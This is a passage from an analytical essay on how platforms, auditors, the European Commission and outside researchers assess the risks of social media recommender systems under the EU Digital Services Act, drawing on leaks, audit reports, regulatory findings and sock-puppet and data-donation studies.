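A company has an incentive to choose the definition that costs it least. Griffin suggests, for instance, that a company could present a tool that keeps advertisers away from unsuitable posts as a protection for children. The optimisation goal is especially likely to escape scrutiny because a company that earns money from attention is unlikely to conclude that seeking attention is the risk. Each company also assesses only its own service, so nobody has to assess the combined effect of all the major platforms seeking attention. Griffin draws mainly on research into risk regulation in other industries and on the wording of the Act, so the argument is more a prediction than a record of how companies behave.

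Letting the state decide would also be dangerous because, as Griffin points out, governments and police could use the duty to reduce risks to press platforms into suppressing activism, often informally and without a court's involvement. Companies and governments may both find it convenient to define risk as bad posts to remove, since this requires only small changes to existing moderation systems and leaves the ranking unchanged.

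Eder shares the worry about state power and looks for someone else to set the standards. Platforms lack credibility because they seek profit. Public debate helps decide who holds public power, so the Commission and national regulators, as public bodies, are poorly placed to set standards for it. Auditors are usually large firms with little experience of content moderation and no special claim to speak for the public. Human rights experts know the law, but rights are too general to settle how a feed should rank posts. Users cannot decide alone, since a platform's effects on an election reach people who have never opened an account.

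Eder proposes a "virtuous loop" in which civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, help to specify the standards a little further each year. The Commission would publish guidelines saying that platforms should consult these groups on every major risk, and a platform that ignored the results would have to justify doing so. The Commission would enforce the consultation but would not write the standards itself. Eder fears that without such guidelines the DSA could weaken civil society, because company lawyers will see any consultation that regulators do not require as a legal risk.

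Consultation has well-known faults, since groups disagree with one another and the best-funded and best-organised tend to be heard. Eder would therefore add social media councils, panels that hear the different groups, seek out neglected views and publish reasoned recommendations. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. The supervision fees that platforms pay the Commission could help fund the groups' research.

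Griffin is more sceptical of participation in general, because the same inequalities of money and access shape who takes part and whose evidence counts. A council would not fully avoid this problem, and the Commission would still judge whether a platform had consulted well enough, so it would have some influence over whose views matter. Eder's proposal is still better than letting the company set the standard, because others can dispute the reasons a council publishes.

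Some of the disagreement can also wait until after the measurement. Suppose researchers find that 4% of the videos in the crisis accounts' feeds concern self-harm. The feed fails if a council has set the limit at 2% and passes if the limit is 5%. If the researchers publish their figure, people who disagree about the limit can at least argue from the same number. Choosing what to measure is still political, so a platform should not make that choice alone.

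### A decision tree for fundamental rights

Fundamental rights come with a legal method for weighing them. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, have turned it into a questionnaire that runs in a web browser. An assessor divides the platform into parts, such as the recommender system and the reporting tools. For each part, they list the people it affects, including those who never use the service, and the rights at stake. The legal questions then follow in a fixed order:

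1. Does this part of the platform interfere with the right?
2. Do clear and public rules provide for the interference?
3. Does it serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting children?
4. Is it proportionate, meaning that it suits the aim, goes no further than necessary and does not cause harm out of proportion to the benefit?

An interference is an infringement only if it lacks this justification. The assessor also rates how severe the interference is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The assessor then rates its practical effects on people's well-being and finances. Vulnerability depends on a person's situation rather than on membership of a fixed group, so it can cover the crisis scenario, where an otherwise resilient adult is at risk for a few weeks.

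Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants. They also had a language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, work through a case about sexualised AI images made without consent, as a different kind of assessor each time. The simulated assessors largely agreed that the images seriously affected human dignity and private life, but differed over other rights. On a scale up to 5, the simulated platform compliance team rated the interference with non-discrimination at 2, the European Commission at 3, the academic at 4 and the campaign group at 5. The auditor found no infringement of consumer protection, while the campaign group found a serious one.

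The paper stresses that these results are synthetic and not empirical evidence. A model asked to play a compliance team may reproduce a stereotype of one. Still, the exercise shows that assessors can answer the same questions about the same facts and reach different ratings. The toolkit's advantage is that it records where they disagree. One simulated disagreement, over financial loss, apparently arose because the compliance team counted the platform's losses instead of the users', a mistake that a single overall score would have hidden.

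Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that the method's division of a platform into parts can obscure risks that arise from how the parts interact. This is a particular problem when testing optimisation goals. A weight on replies, for example, affects what people write as well as what they see, and an assessor who looks only at the recommender system could miss the effect on what they write.

### When values conflict

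Protecting one value can damage another. Griffin gives the example of a measure that reduces political disinformation but also suppresses independent political news. Similarly, a company that wants less abuse in its feed might give a larger negative weight to the probability that a user will report a post. Because some people report political opinions they dislike as well as abuse, lawful political posts would also lose reach.

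The invented figures below show how many of every million views go to each kind of post under the current ranking and three alternatives.

| | Abusive posts | Lawful political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Version A | 12,000 | 135,000 |
| Version B | 14,000 | 145,500 |
| Version C | 15,000 | 130,000 |

Testing can rule out version C, which has more abuse and less political speech than either A or B, but it cannot establish which of A and B is better. Compared with B, version A prevents another 2,000 views of abuse but loses 10,500 views of political posts, or about five for each view of abuse prevented. The legal test of proportionality is of limited help here. It favours the less restrictive of two equally effective measures, but B is both less restrictive and less effective than A. Somebody still has to decide how much political speech it is worth losing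 to spare people that abuse.

The totals can also hide differences between groups. Version A reduces views of political posts by 10% overall. If activists from a small minority received 15,000 of the original 150,000 views and now receive 9,000, they have lost 40% of their views, while everyone else has lost less than 7%. A council that would accept a 10% loss spread evenly might well reject this one.

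The comparison also depends on how long the test runs. Stray and colleagues describe a tension between free expression and safety, since people may feel threatened if others can say anything they like. Those who feel threatened may stop posting, so a feed with less abuse could eventually contain more political speech from people who had stopped. A week-long test would count the lost views but end before these people started posting again.

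Article 35's duty to consider fundamental rights does not settle the choice between A and B, and Griffin finds little guidance in the Act on resolving such conflicts. The company can therefore choose A, report that views of abuse fell by 40%, and leave B out of its assessment.

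## Can a platform's own assessment of its goals be relied on?

A company that reports version A's good result and leaves out version B has written nothing false, but readers of its assessment cannot know that it had another option. Supporters of outside testing think that readers of risk assessments are usually in this position, and that an assessment deserves little trust until someone else has examined the ranking.

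### The argument for outside testing

Their argument has five steps:

1. The optimisation goal affects what people see, and through that some of the risks in Article 34.
2. Only the company knows its full goal and the results of its own experiments.
3. The company makes money from the goal.
4. The company chooses which harms to look for, how to measure them and how much harm is too much.
5. A reader therefore cannot tell a sound assessment from a convenient one.

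The argument applies more strongly to some services than to others. X has published its ranking weights, so outsiders know part of its goal, though not the metrics and test results behind each change. Wikipedia also has to write an assessment, but it sells no advertising and gains little from keeping people scrolling. Any particular assessment may still be correct, but readers would have difficulty telling, because an honest company and a dishonest one could publish the same text.

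Some people conclude from this that no assessment is reliable unless outsiders have tested the goal. Others draw the weaker conclusion that outside testing gives people better reason to trust an assessment.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two claims differ. Suppose half of all platforms have a goal that causes serious harm, and 90% of the harmless platforms publish a reassuring assessment. Suppose also that 90% of harmless platforms and 40% of harmful ones pass an outside test.

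| Share of harmful platforms that publish a reassuring assessment | Chance of harm after reading the assessment | Chance of harm if the platform also passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose the chance that a platform is harmful is 50% before anyone reads its assessment. If 80% of harmful platforms publish a reassuring assessment, reading one tells you almost nothing. If only 10% do, the text alone is good evidence and the strong claim is false. The weak claim holds in both cases, because the test helps as long as it does not repeat the company's own mistakes. The dispute over the strong claim is therefore largely a factual one about how often companies with harmful goals publish reassuring assessments.

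### The case for self-assessment

A company's engineers know its recommender system better than any outsider could. They can run A/B tests on the live service, look up what a small group of users saw and examine a change before it launches. People without that knowledge might write an assessment that is independent but worse.

Companies also have reasons to be truthful, since the Commission can fine them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) mentions that the Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The yearly outside audits also find problems. In the first round, auditors found most platforms only partly compliant with the Act, and only Wikipedia got a clean result.

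Some assessments also contain admissions that a company concerned only with looking good would have left out. YouTube discussed the risk that its design might "stimulate behavioral addictions in children", and TikTok has acknowledged that its recommender system may contribute to extended use.

However, the threat of a fine works best against false statements, and an assessment that never mentions the launch metric contains no false statement about it. The Commission can also penalise a company for leaving out something important, but it first has to discover what is missing.

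### What companies knew and outsiders did not

In January 2018, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and said the change would be good for their well-being. The public learned the new goal, but not the ranking weights or what the company's researchers later found.

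Those details came out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, released a large set of internal documents. They showed that Facebook's ranking promoted inflammatory posts more, even when the posts contained misinformation (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*). The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the documents, said that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty. It also reported that staff had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread better. One Polish party told Facebook that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80%. This is only the party's own estimate, but it concerns the effect on writers, which experiments on individual readers don't measure.

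Facebook's data scientists proposed weakening part of the formula that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts on civic and health topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to go further if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure the researchers had mainly complained about. Facebook replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

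Defenders and critics of self-assessment can both cite this case. Facebook's own researchers found the problem using data that no outsider had, as defenders would expect. But the public found out only because an employee leaked the documents. The *Digital Services Act* did not exist yet and Facebook had no duty to publish the findings, so the case cannot show what a company would tell a regulator that could fine it.

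*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on a more recent leak, a confidential company document that Bloomberg obtained. It reports that TikTok had developed a ranking change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, and withheld it from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok's internal review found he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggle.

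A/B tests normally withhold a change from some users, and a company needs such a group to learn whether a safety measure works. This test matters here because it measured how much engagement TikTok lost with a safer feed, and outsiders learned of this more than four years later. A lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok also gave some minors safety tools that did not work, during experiments on engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026).

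### What the published assessments contain

Nineteen services published their first assessments and audit reports in November 2024, thousands of pages in all. In an early review of these documents, *Advancing Platform Accountability*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University found that companies wrote a lot about harmful posts and much less about how their own designs might cause harm.

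Snap, for instance, wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content. It presented disappearing messages only as a benefit and did not meaningfully assess "streaks", a feature that rewards friends for exchanging messages on consecutive days. Facebook did not meaningfully consider excessive use. YouTube did better by asking directly whether its design could be addictive for children. Its auditor confirmed that minors get reminders to take a break and no notifications between 10pm and 8am. But neither the company nor the auditor reported whether children spent less time on YouTube as a result, although companies routinely track this.

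In the United States, lawsuits have revealed internal research on some of the same subjects. The first two rows below come from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's review, and the third comes from its later overview, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

| Company | In the European assessment or audit | Internal material cited in American lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | The auditor found "proportionate measures" to protect minors | A third of teenage girls and 30% of teenage boys had experienced unwanted contact |
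| Meta | Instagram bans sexual exploitation and offers parents supervision tools | In one week, nearly 20% of users aged 13 to 15 received unwanted sexually explicit content |
| TikTok | Minors and parents can set daily limits on screen time | Staff believed that such tools would do little to reduce harmful use |

Plaintiffs choose the extracts that help them most, and the figures may not apply to Europe. The companies may also have shown this research to their auditors privately. But someone who read only the published assessments would not have known the research existed.

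The overview adds that the first round provided no new information on risks or how well the companies' measures worked. The institute wants future assessments to cover product teams' high-level goals and the combined results of their design experiments. Readers would learn a good deal about launch metrics from this.

Even the ratings are hard to interpret. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared social media companies' reports from the first two rounds. Snapchat rated the severity of risks on a three-level scale, Pinterest used four levels, several others used five, and Google used no scale. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5, from illegal hate speech at tier 4 and from copyright infringement at tier 2. After accounting for its countermeasures, it rated all three at tier 2. Facebook did not give separate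 figures for severity and probability, so readers cannot retrace how it reached these ratings.

Watolla also points to how X describes its risks. X writes that many of them are extensions of offline risks, and that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". This is reasonable for fraud or terrorism, but it directs attention to people who misuse the service and away from the ranking, which X controls.

National regulators could in principle supply a second opinion through the European Board for Digital Services, where they work together. The Board must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla judges that the first report summarises what companies and campaign groups had written without examining whether any of it was right. The Board itself states that the report does not evaluate whether companies comply.

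TikTok's 2025 assessment deals with the recommender system in more detail. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for similar videos that break no rules but may harm people who see them repeatedly. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company acknowledges that recommendations based on users' interests and past engagement may narrow what they see. The company attributes risks to adults' well-being to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". These passages describe the feed's inputs and possible harms, but not the quantity the feed maximises.

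TikTok gives one set of risk ratings to a broad category that includes extended use, repeated exposure, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the risk as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium afterwards. Because the ratings cover the whole category, progress against dangerous challenges could lower them even if the feed became more repetitive.

TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row. The company does not disclose how much repetition it allows, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". As evidence for the medium rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, such as lawful videos about loneliness, so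 removals cannot show whether it works.

The reports published in late 2026 are more specific in places. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protections for children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks to its list, use of the app by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Google added risks from people discussing suicide with chatbots. This suggests that companies write fuller assessments when the Commission specifies what it expects. But covering more topics does not necessarily improve the evidence. For example, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated, but did not make clear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on its platform or a small part of them. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports do not establish whether the companies are keeping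 people safe.

### What the auditors checked

The Act requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language, and the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Auditors check these duties, but the Act leaves the key terms undefined and companies often supply their own definitions, so an audit may not give an independent account of a platform's goal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the first audits of six platforms.

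| Platform | Definition of "main parameters" the company gave its auditor | How the auditor checked the recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None | Interviewed managers, read documentation and looked at one sample change |
| YouTube | None | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Pinterest | The criteria "most significant in determining the information suggested" | Read code and documentation |
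| Snap | "Primary factors determining output" | Read code and documentation, and checked a sample of systems |
| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals that inform recommender systems" | Examined the design of the settings and whether they changed the recommendations |
| X | None | Read documents, and cut back planned tests because the necessary experts were unavailable |

The result of an audit can depend on how "main parameters" is defined. TikTok's three broad categories are information about the user, the content and interactions. If the company raised the weight on replies from 5 to 27, these categories would stay the same, and an auditor could correctly confirm that TikTok had described its main parameters. The institute could not tell from the reports whether auditors had looked at predictions or weights at all.

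Audits of compliance with the rules on advertising to children have the same problem. The Act bans advertisements based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's audits judged this by the age the user had stated. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 therefore counts as an adult, and Meta can pass the audit without anyone checking how many such users it has.

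Solarova and colleagues closely read four of the first audit reports, Ernst & Young's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two services differently. Ernst & Young wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure. KPMG stated that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommender systems.

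TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other companies received positive ones for claims that were no easier to verify. If this is typical, companies benefit when their auditor does not mention doubts. But the pattern comes from only four reports, and Ernst & Young wrote all three favourable ones, so it may simply reflect a difference between two firms. Solarova and colleagues also had only the public versions, which omit the confidential annexes describing the technical work.

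A deeper objection is that the audit method doesn't suit recommender systems. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, in which they read documents, interview managers and check that a control works at a particular moment. This makes sense for a rule that two people must approve each payment, because the rule normally keeps working until somebody changes it. But a recommender system constantly learns from new data and is constantly changed by engineers, so a setting that worked in March may have little effect by June.

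An auditor who relies on a company's own account of its system can also repeat its errors. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons that TikTok gives users for its recommendations. The researchers ran accounts that had never left a comment, yet for 34% of the videos TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". If an audit takes such explanations at face value, a harmful platform would pass it almost as easily as a harmless one, even if the auditor is independent.

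### What it means that the company pays

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Solarova and colleagues use the term "audit capture" for the danger that auditors come to depend on the platforms they examine. This can happen without anyone lying, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again can accept a convenient definition or settle for an interview when a test was possible.

Under Article 37, an audit firm's fee may not depend on the result, and the firm may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. For a year before and after the audit, it also may not sell the company other services related to the matters it audits. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still decides whether to hire the firm again the next year.

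Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit also pay them. But they work to detailed accounting standards, so another accountant can judge whether they did the job properly. The first auditors under the Digital Services Act had no comparable standards for recommender systems. This gave them more freedom to choose an easy test and left outsiders with less basis for objecting.

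Paid auditors sometimes oppose their clients. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir.

This counts against the idea that payment decides the outcome, but it is weaker evidence about optimisation goals. Anyone can visit Pornhub and see whether it asks for proof of age, so an auditor who approved of the missing checks would have looked foolish. Outsiders cannot see whether an auditor overlooked a launch metric, so a lenient auditor risks its reputation much less.

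### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has started to challenge assessments directly. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok had twice failed to assess a risk properly, and Meta once. Each company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to confirm a breach and impose a fine. The proceedings have no fixed deadline.

The first finding, in February, concerned features that keep people on TikTok, such as endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the personalised feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission had examined TikTok's internal data and documents as well as its published assessments.

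Both signs are closely related to launch metrics such as session length and return visits. If a new ranking makes people open the app more often, an engineer may see this as a success, while a risk assessor may see it as a warning. A company that leaves the figure out of its assessment doesn't have to explain which interpretation is right.

The finding against Meta on 3 December concerned scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission found that millions of them had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had not sufficiently assessed common tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending an investment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. If the Commission is right, four rounds of assessment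 and auditing did not solve a problem that Meta had identified.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It said it had removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams and 159 million advertisements in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). These figures show that Meta is acting, but not how many scams its users still see. The case is also only indirectly about optimisation goals, because it concerns paid advertisements and checks on advertisers.

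The November finding against TikTok concerns the platform's optimisation goal itself. Commission officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The risk at issue is "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. In its own assessments, TikTok had identified some of the problems but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly.

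In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) describes how the Commission reached this view. Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that the dispersion models were ineffective, that resetting the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

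The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want to see instead of on signals such as viewing time. It also wants the company to test its recommender systems regularly (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had been cooperative so far. TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

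One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is evidence against the most demanding version of the strong claim, that outsiders must examine the code and weights before anyone can judge an assessment. But the Commission is itself an outsider, and it used powers that ordinary researchers lack to get internal documents and data. Its investigation therefore supports the view that somebody other than the company has to check, but it does not settle how much access they need.

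The TikTok assessment also shows that the fifth step of the argument is too strong. Isola noticed from the published text alone that removal figures cannot show whether dispersion works, so readers can sometimes recognise a weak assessment without testing anything. Confirming a good one is much harder, because a company could cite suitable evidence and leave out the experiments that went badly.

These findings do not show how often companies with harmful goals publish reassuring assessments, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem and the three findings concern only two companies. Its investigations are also slow. It opened the proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view, while Meta continued its yearly assessments.

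The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. TikTok can challenge the evidence, but independent researchers cannot repeat the tests. For now, anyone else who wants to know whether the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" has to trust either the regulator or the company.

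## What can outsiders learn without the platform's cooperation?

Anyone with an account can watch what a feed recommends, so researchers can check some of a company's claims without its help. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, reviewed the ways of doing this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They started with about 300 studies, picked out 40 for full review and sorted the methods by purpose:

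- Risk-uncovering studies start from a chance observation. Users of Booking.com, for example, noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting different scores and alerted others.
- Reverse-engineering studies vary one input, such as a user's location, and record how the output changes.
- Interface design studies examine how buttons and layout steer behaviour. When Facebook added an angry-face reaction in 2016, it gave users a new way to express anger and its ranking a new action to optimise for.
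- Risk-measuring studies estimate how much an algorithm contributes to a particular harm.

Reverse engineering comes closest to testing an optimisation goal, but showing that an input affects recommendations does not reveal the goal. If an account that lingers on cookery videos gets more of them, the system is using viewing time as evidence of interest. It may use that evidence to predict further viewing, replies or purchases. Panigutti and colleagues point out that the methods open to outsiders typically share this limit, because outsiders can examine inputs and outputs but not what happens in between.

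### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run the accounts themselves. The usual steps are:

1. Create new accounts that differ in one respect, plus control accounts with no particular interests.
2. Condition the accounts by having them watch, like or follow certain material.
3. Check that the feed now reflects the intended interest.
4. Record the recommendations and compare the groups.

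Checking a TikTok feed without influencing it is difficult because videos play as soon as they load, which can give the system new data about the account. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which ran 25 accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25, needed a way to collect recommendations without registering a view.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used artificial accounts on a much larger scale. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party and then scrolled through the For You feed for six days. The team matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because phones lost their connection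 or TikTok flagged accounts as bots.

The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Accounts conditioned on Republican videos received about 11.5% more material aligned with their own party than accounts conditioned on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. The researchers built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the skew, but the skew was larger than every model predicted.

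That result does not rule out an engagement goal. The team does not list viewing time among its measures, and nobody outside TikTok can see the platform's predictions for a particular user. The team writes in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that it cannot tell whether the skew comes from deliberate design, the system's response to the available videos, or both. The available videos also differed, with the Republican channels more often belonging to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

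Simple bots follow a script, which makes them unlike real users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, let a language model decide how each account would react to each post. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election, with 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political views. The 80 accounts for each persona all followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location to the platform. This allowed the researchers to estimate the platform's response to one signal:

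response = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average. The signals s₁ and s₀ could be displayed ages of 55 and 25, and π is how the persona behaves, which stays the same. Comparing real 55-year-olds with real 25-year-olds would mix the platform's response to age with differences in how the two groups behave.

Across more than 200,000 recorded posts, X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning material than its chronological feed. Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average. But an audit that reported only averages would have missed that these changes shifted some personas' feeds in one direction and others in the opposite direction, and that significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance.

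Results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits after more than three years. The earlier audits had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, while the new one found that watching a video did. TikTok may have changed its system, or the system may never have received most of the new audit's likes and follows. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used TikTok only through its website.

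*Algorithms and democracy* (2026), a report by the Finnish organisation Sitra, found that the actions of artificial accounts had no consistent effect on their recommendations. Sitra concludes that users cannot reliably influence what the algorithm chooses. That may be true, but the conclusion calls for caution because the result could be the same if the platform failed to record some of the accounts' actions.

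### Data from real users

Donated data show what real people watched. Users in the European Union can request a copy of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and give it to researchers, whose software removes private messages and other sensitive details. The researchers then look up each video and often combine the viewing history with survey answers.

Many people invited to donate their data drop out. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 TikTok users who had completed a survey. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never came back, probably because of privacy concerns, which left at most 227 donors, or 14% of those invited. If heavy users are more embarrassed about their histories than light users, the sample will understate heavy use.

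TikTok's viewing history covers only the last 180 days and gives a link and a start time for each video. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes how researchers can use the start times to estimate how long someone watched each video. If one video starts at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:30, the person probably watched the first for 30 seconds, or half of a one-minute video. The method fails for the last video in a session, and somebody who puts the phone down for ten minutes may appear to have watched for ten minutes. The history also omits videos the system considered and rejected, which researchers would need to reconstruct a ranking.

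### Public posts

Scraping software opens public pages and copies what they display, such as the text, the date and the number of likes. Researchers choose the accounts or search terms, run the software repeatedly and classify the posts. The software breaks when a platform changes its page layout, and many platforms' terms of service restrict scraping. Some platforms offer researchers an application programming interface (API) that supplies structured data, but the company decides what to include.

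Outsiders can use large collections of public posts to study what people publish and react to. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. This finding cannot show how TikTok's ranking treated those videos. A toxic video may get twice as many likes because viewers are twice as likely to like it, or because the feed shows it to twice as many people.

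It is also hard to know what a collection of posts represents. *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of three tools for collecting TikTok data, doubts that manual collection, scraping or APIs can provide samples that support general conclusions. Posts also disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) tested whether official APIs would return the posts that artificial accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram during two election campaigns. The requests were made up to several months later, so some of the gaps in the results reflect deletions and moderation in the meantime.

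### Rearranging a real feed

Researchers can use a browser extension to change how posts are ranked for real users. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends to a user's computer and forwards them to the researchers' server. The server reorders them, and may remove some or add others, before they appear on the screen. Because the researchers assign users to the new ranking at random, they can measure its effect on behaviour and opinions, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X.

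In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension took the top 30 to 50 items from each Facebook, Reddit or X feed. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million reactions to them. The data are much richer than a donated history, but the sample shrank in a similar way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The experiment also did not cover phones, where most social media use happens.

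Such an experiment gives little evidence about the platform's own goal. People spent more time on X under the new rankings, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether X was pursuing a goal other than viewing time or pursuing viewing time badly.

### Building an indicator from several sources

A risk assessment needs to connect such data to a risk. In *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*, a report for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) show how outsiders could do this for elections. The report concerns "asymmetric amplification", which they define as an unequal distribution of political content caused by ranking systems, relative to a neutral or alternative baseline.

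They divide the severity of a risk into scale (how intense the effect is), scope (how widely it spreads) and remediability (how far anyone can reverse it). For each, they list signals researchers could look for and ways to measure them, 15 indicators in all. The table gives four of these indicators, with the relevant data that platforms' APIs typically provide and the data they typically withhold.

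| Indicator | Typically available | Commonly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach asymmetry: one side consistently reaches more people | Likes, shares and comments | Number of unique viewers, viewing time |
| Boosted content: some posts get disproportionate help | Number of shares | Whether the algorithm gave priority to a post |
| Demographic skew: some groups see far more of it | A few details from users' profiles | Reliable breakdowns of the audience |
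| Persistence: harmful posts keep having an effect | Whether a post still exists | Whether the platform quietly reduced its reach |

No single source fills these gaps. Suppose two parties each publish 200 videos before an election, and party A's get 2 million views while party B's get 1 million. An API can supply the number of videos and reactions, and scraping can add any view counts the site displays. Donated histories can show whether party A's views came from a few enthusiasts or a broad public. Researchers can use artificial accounts to test whether the feed recommends party A more often to new users who have shown no preference.

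Even if all four indicators gave the same result, they would not fully meet the definition, which requires the ranking to be the cause. People may simply prefer Party A's videos. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues acknowledge that proving the role of algorithmic design is "hardly possible in the current data access environment". Their indicators are therefore better for showing that coverage is unequal than for explaining why. Regulators and courts would still have to decide how much inequality makes a risk systemic.

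### What the order of two posts reveals

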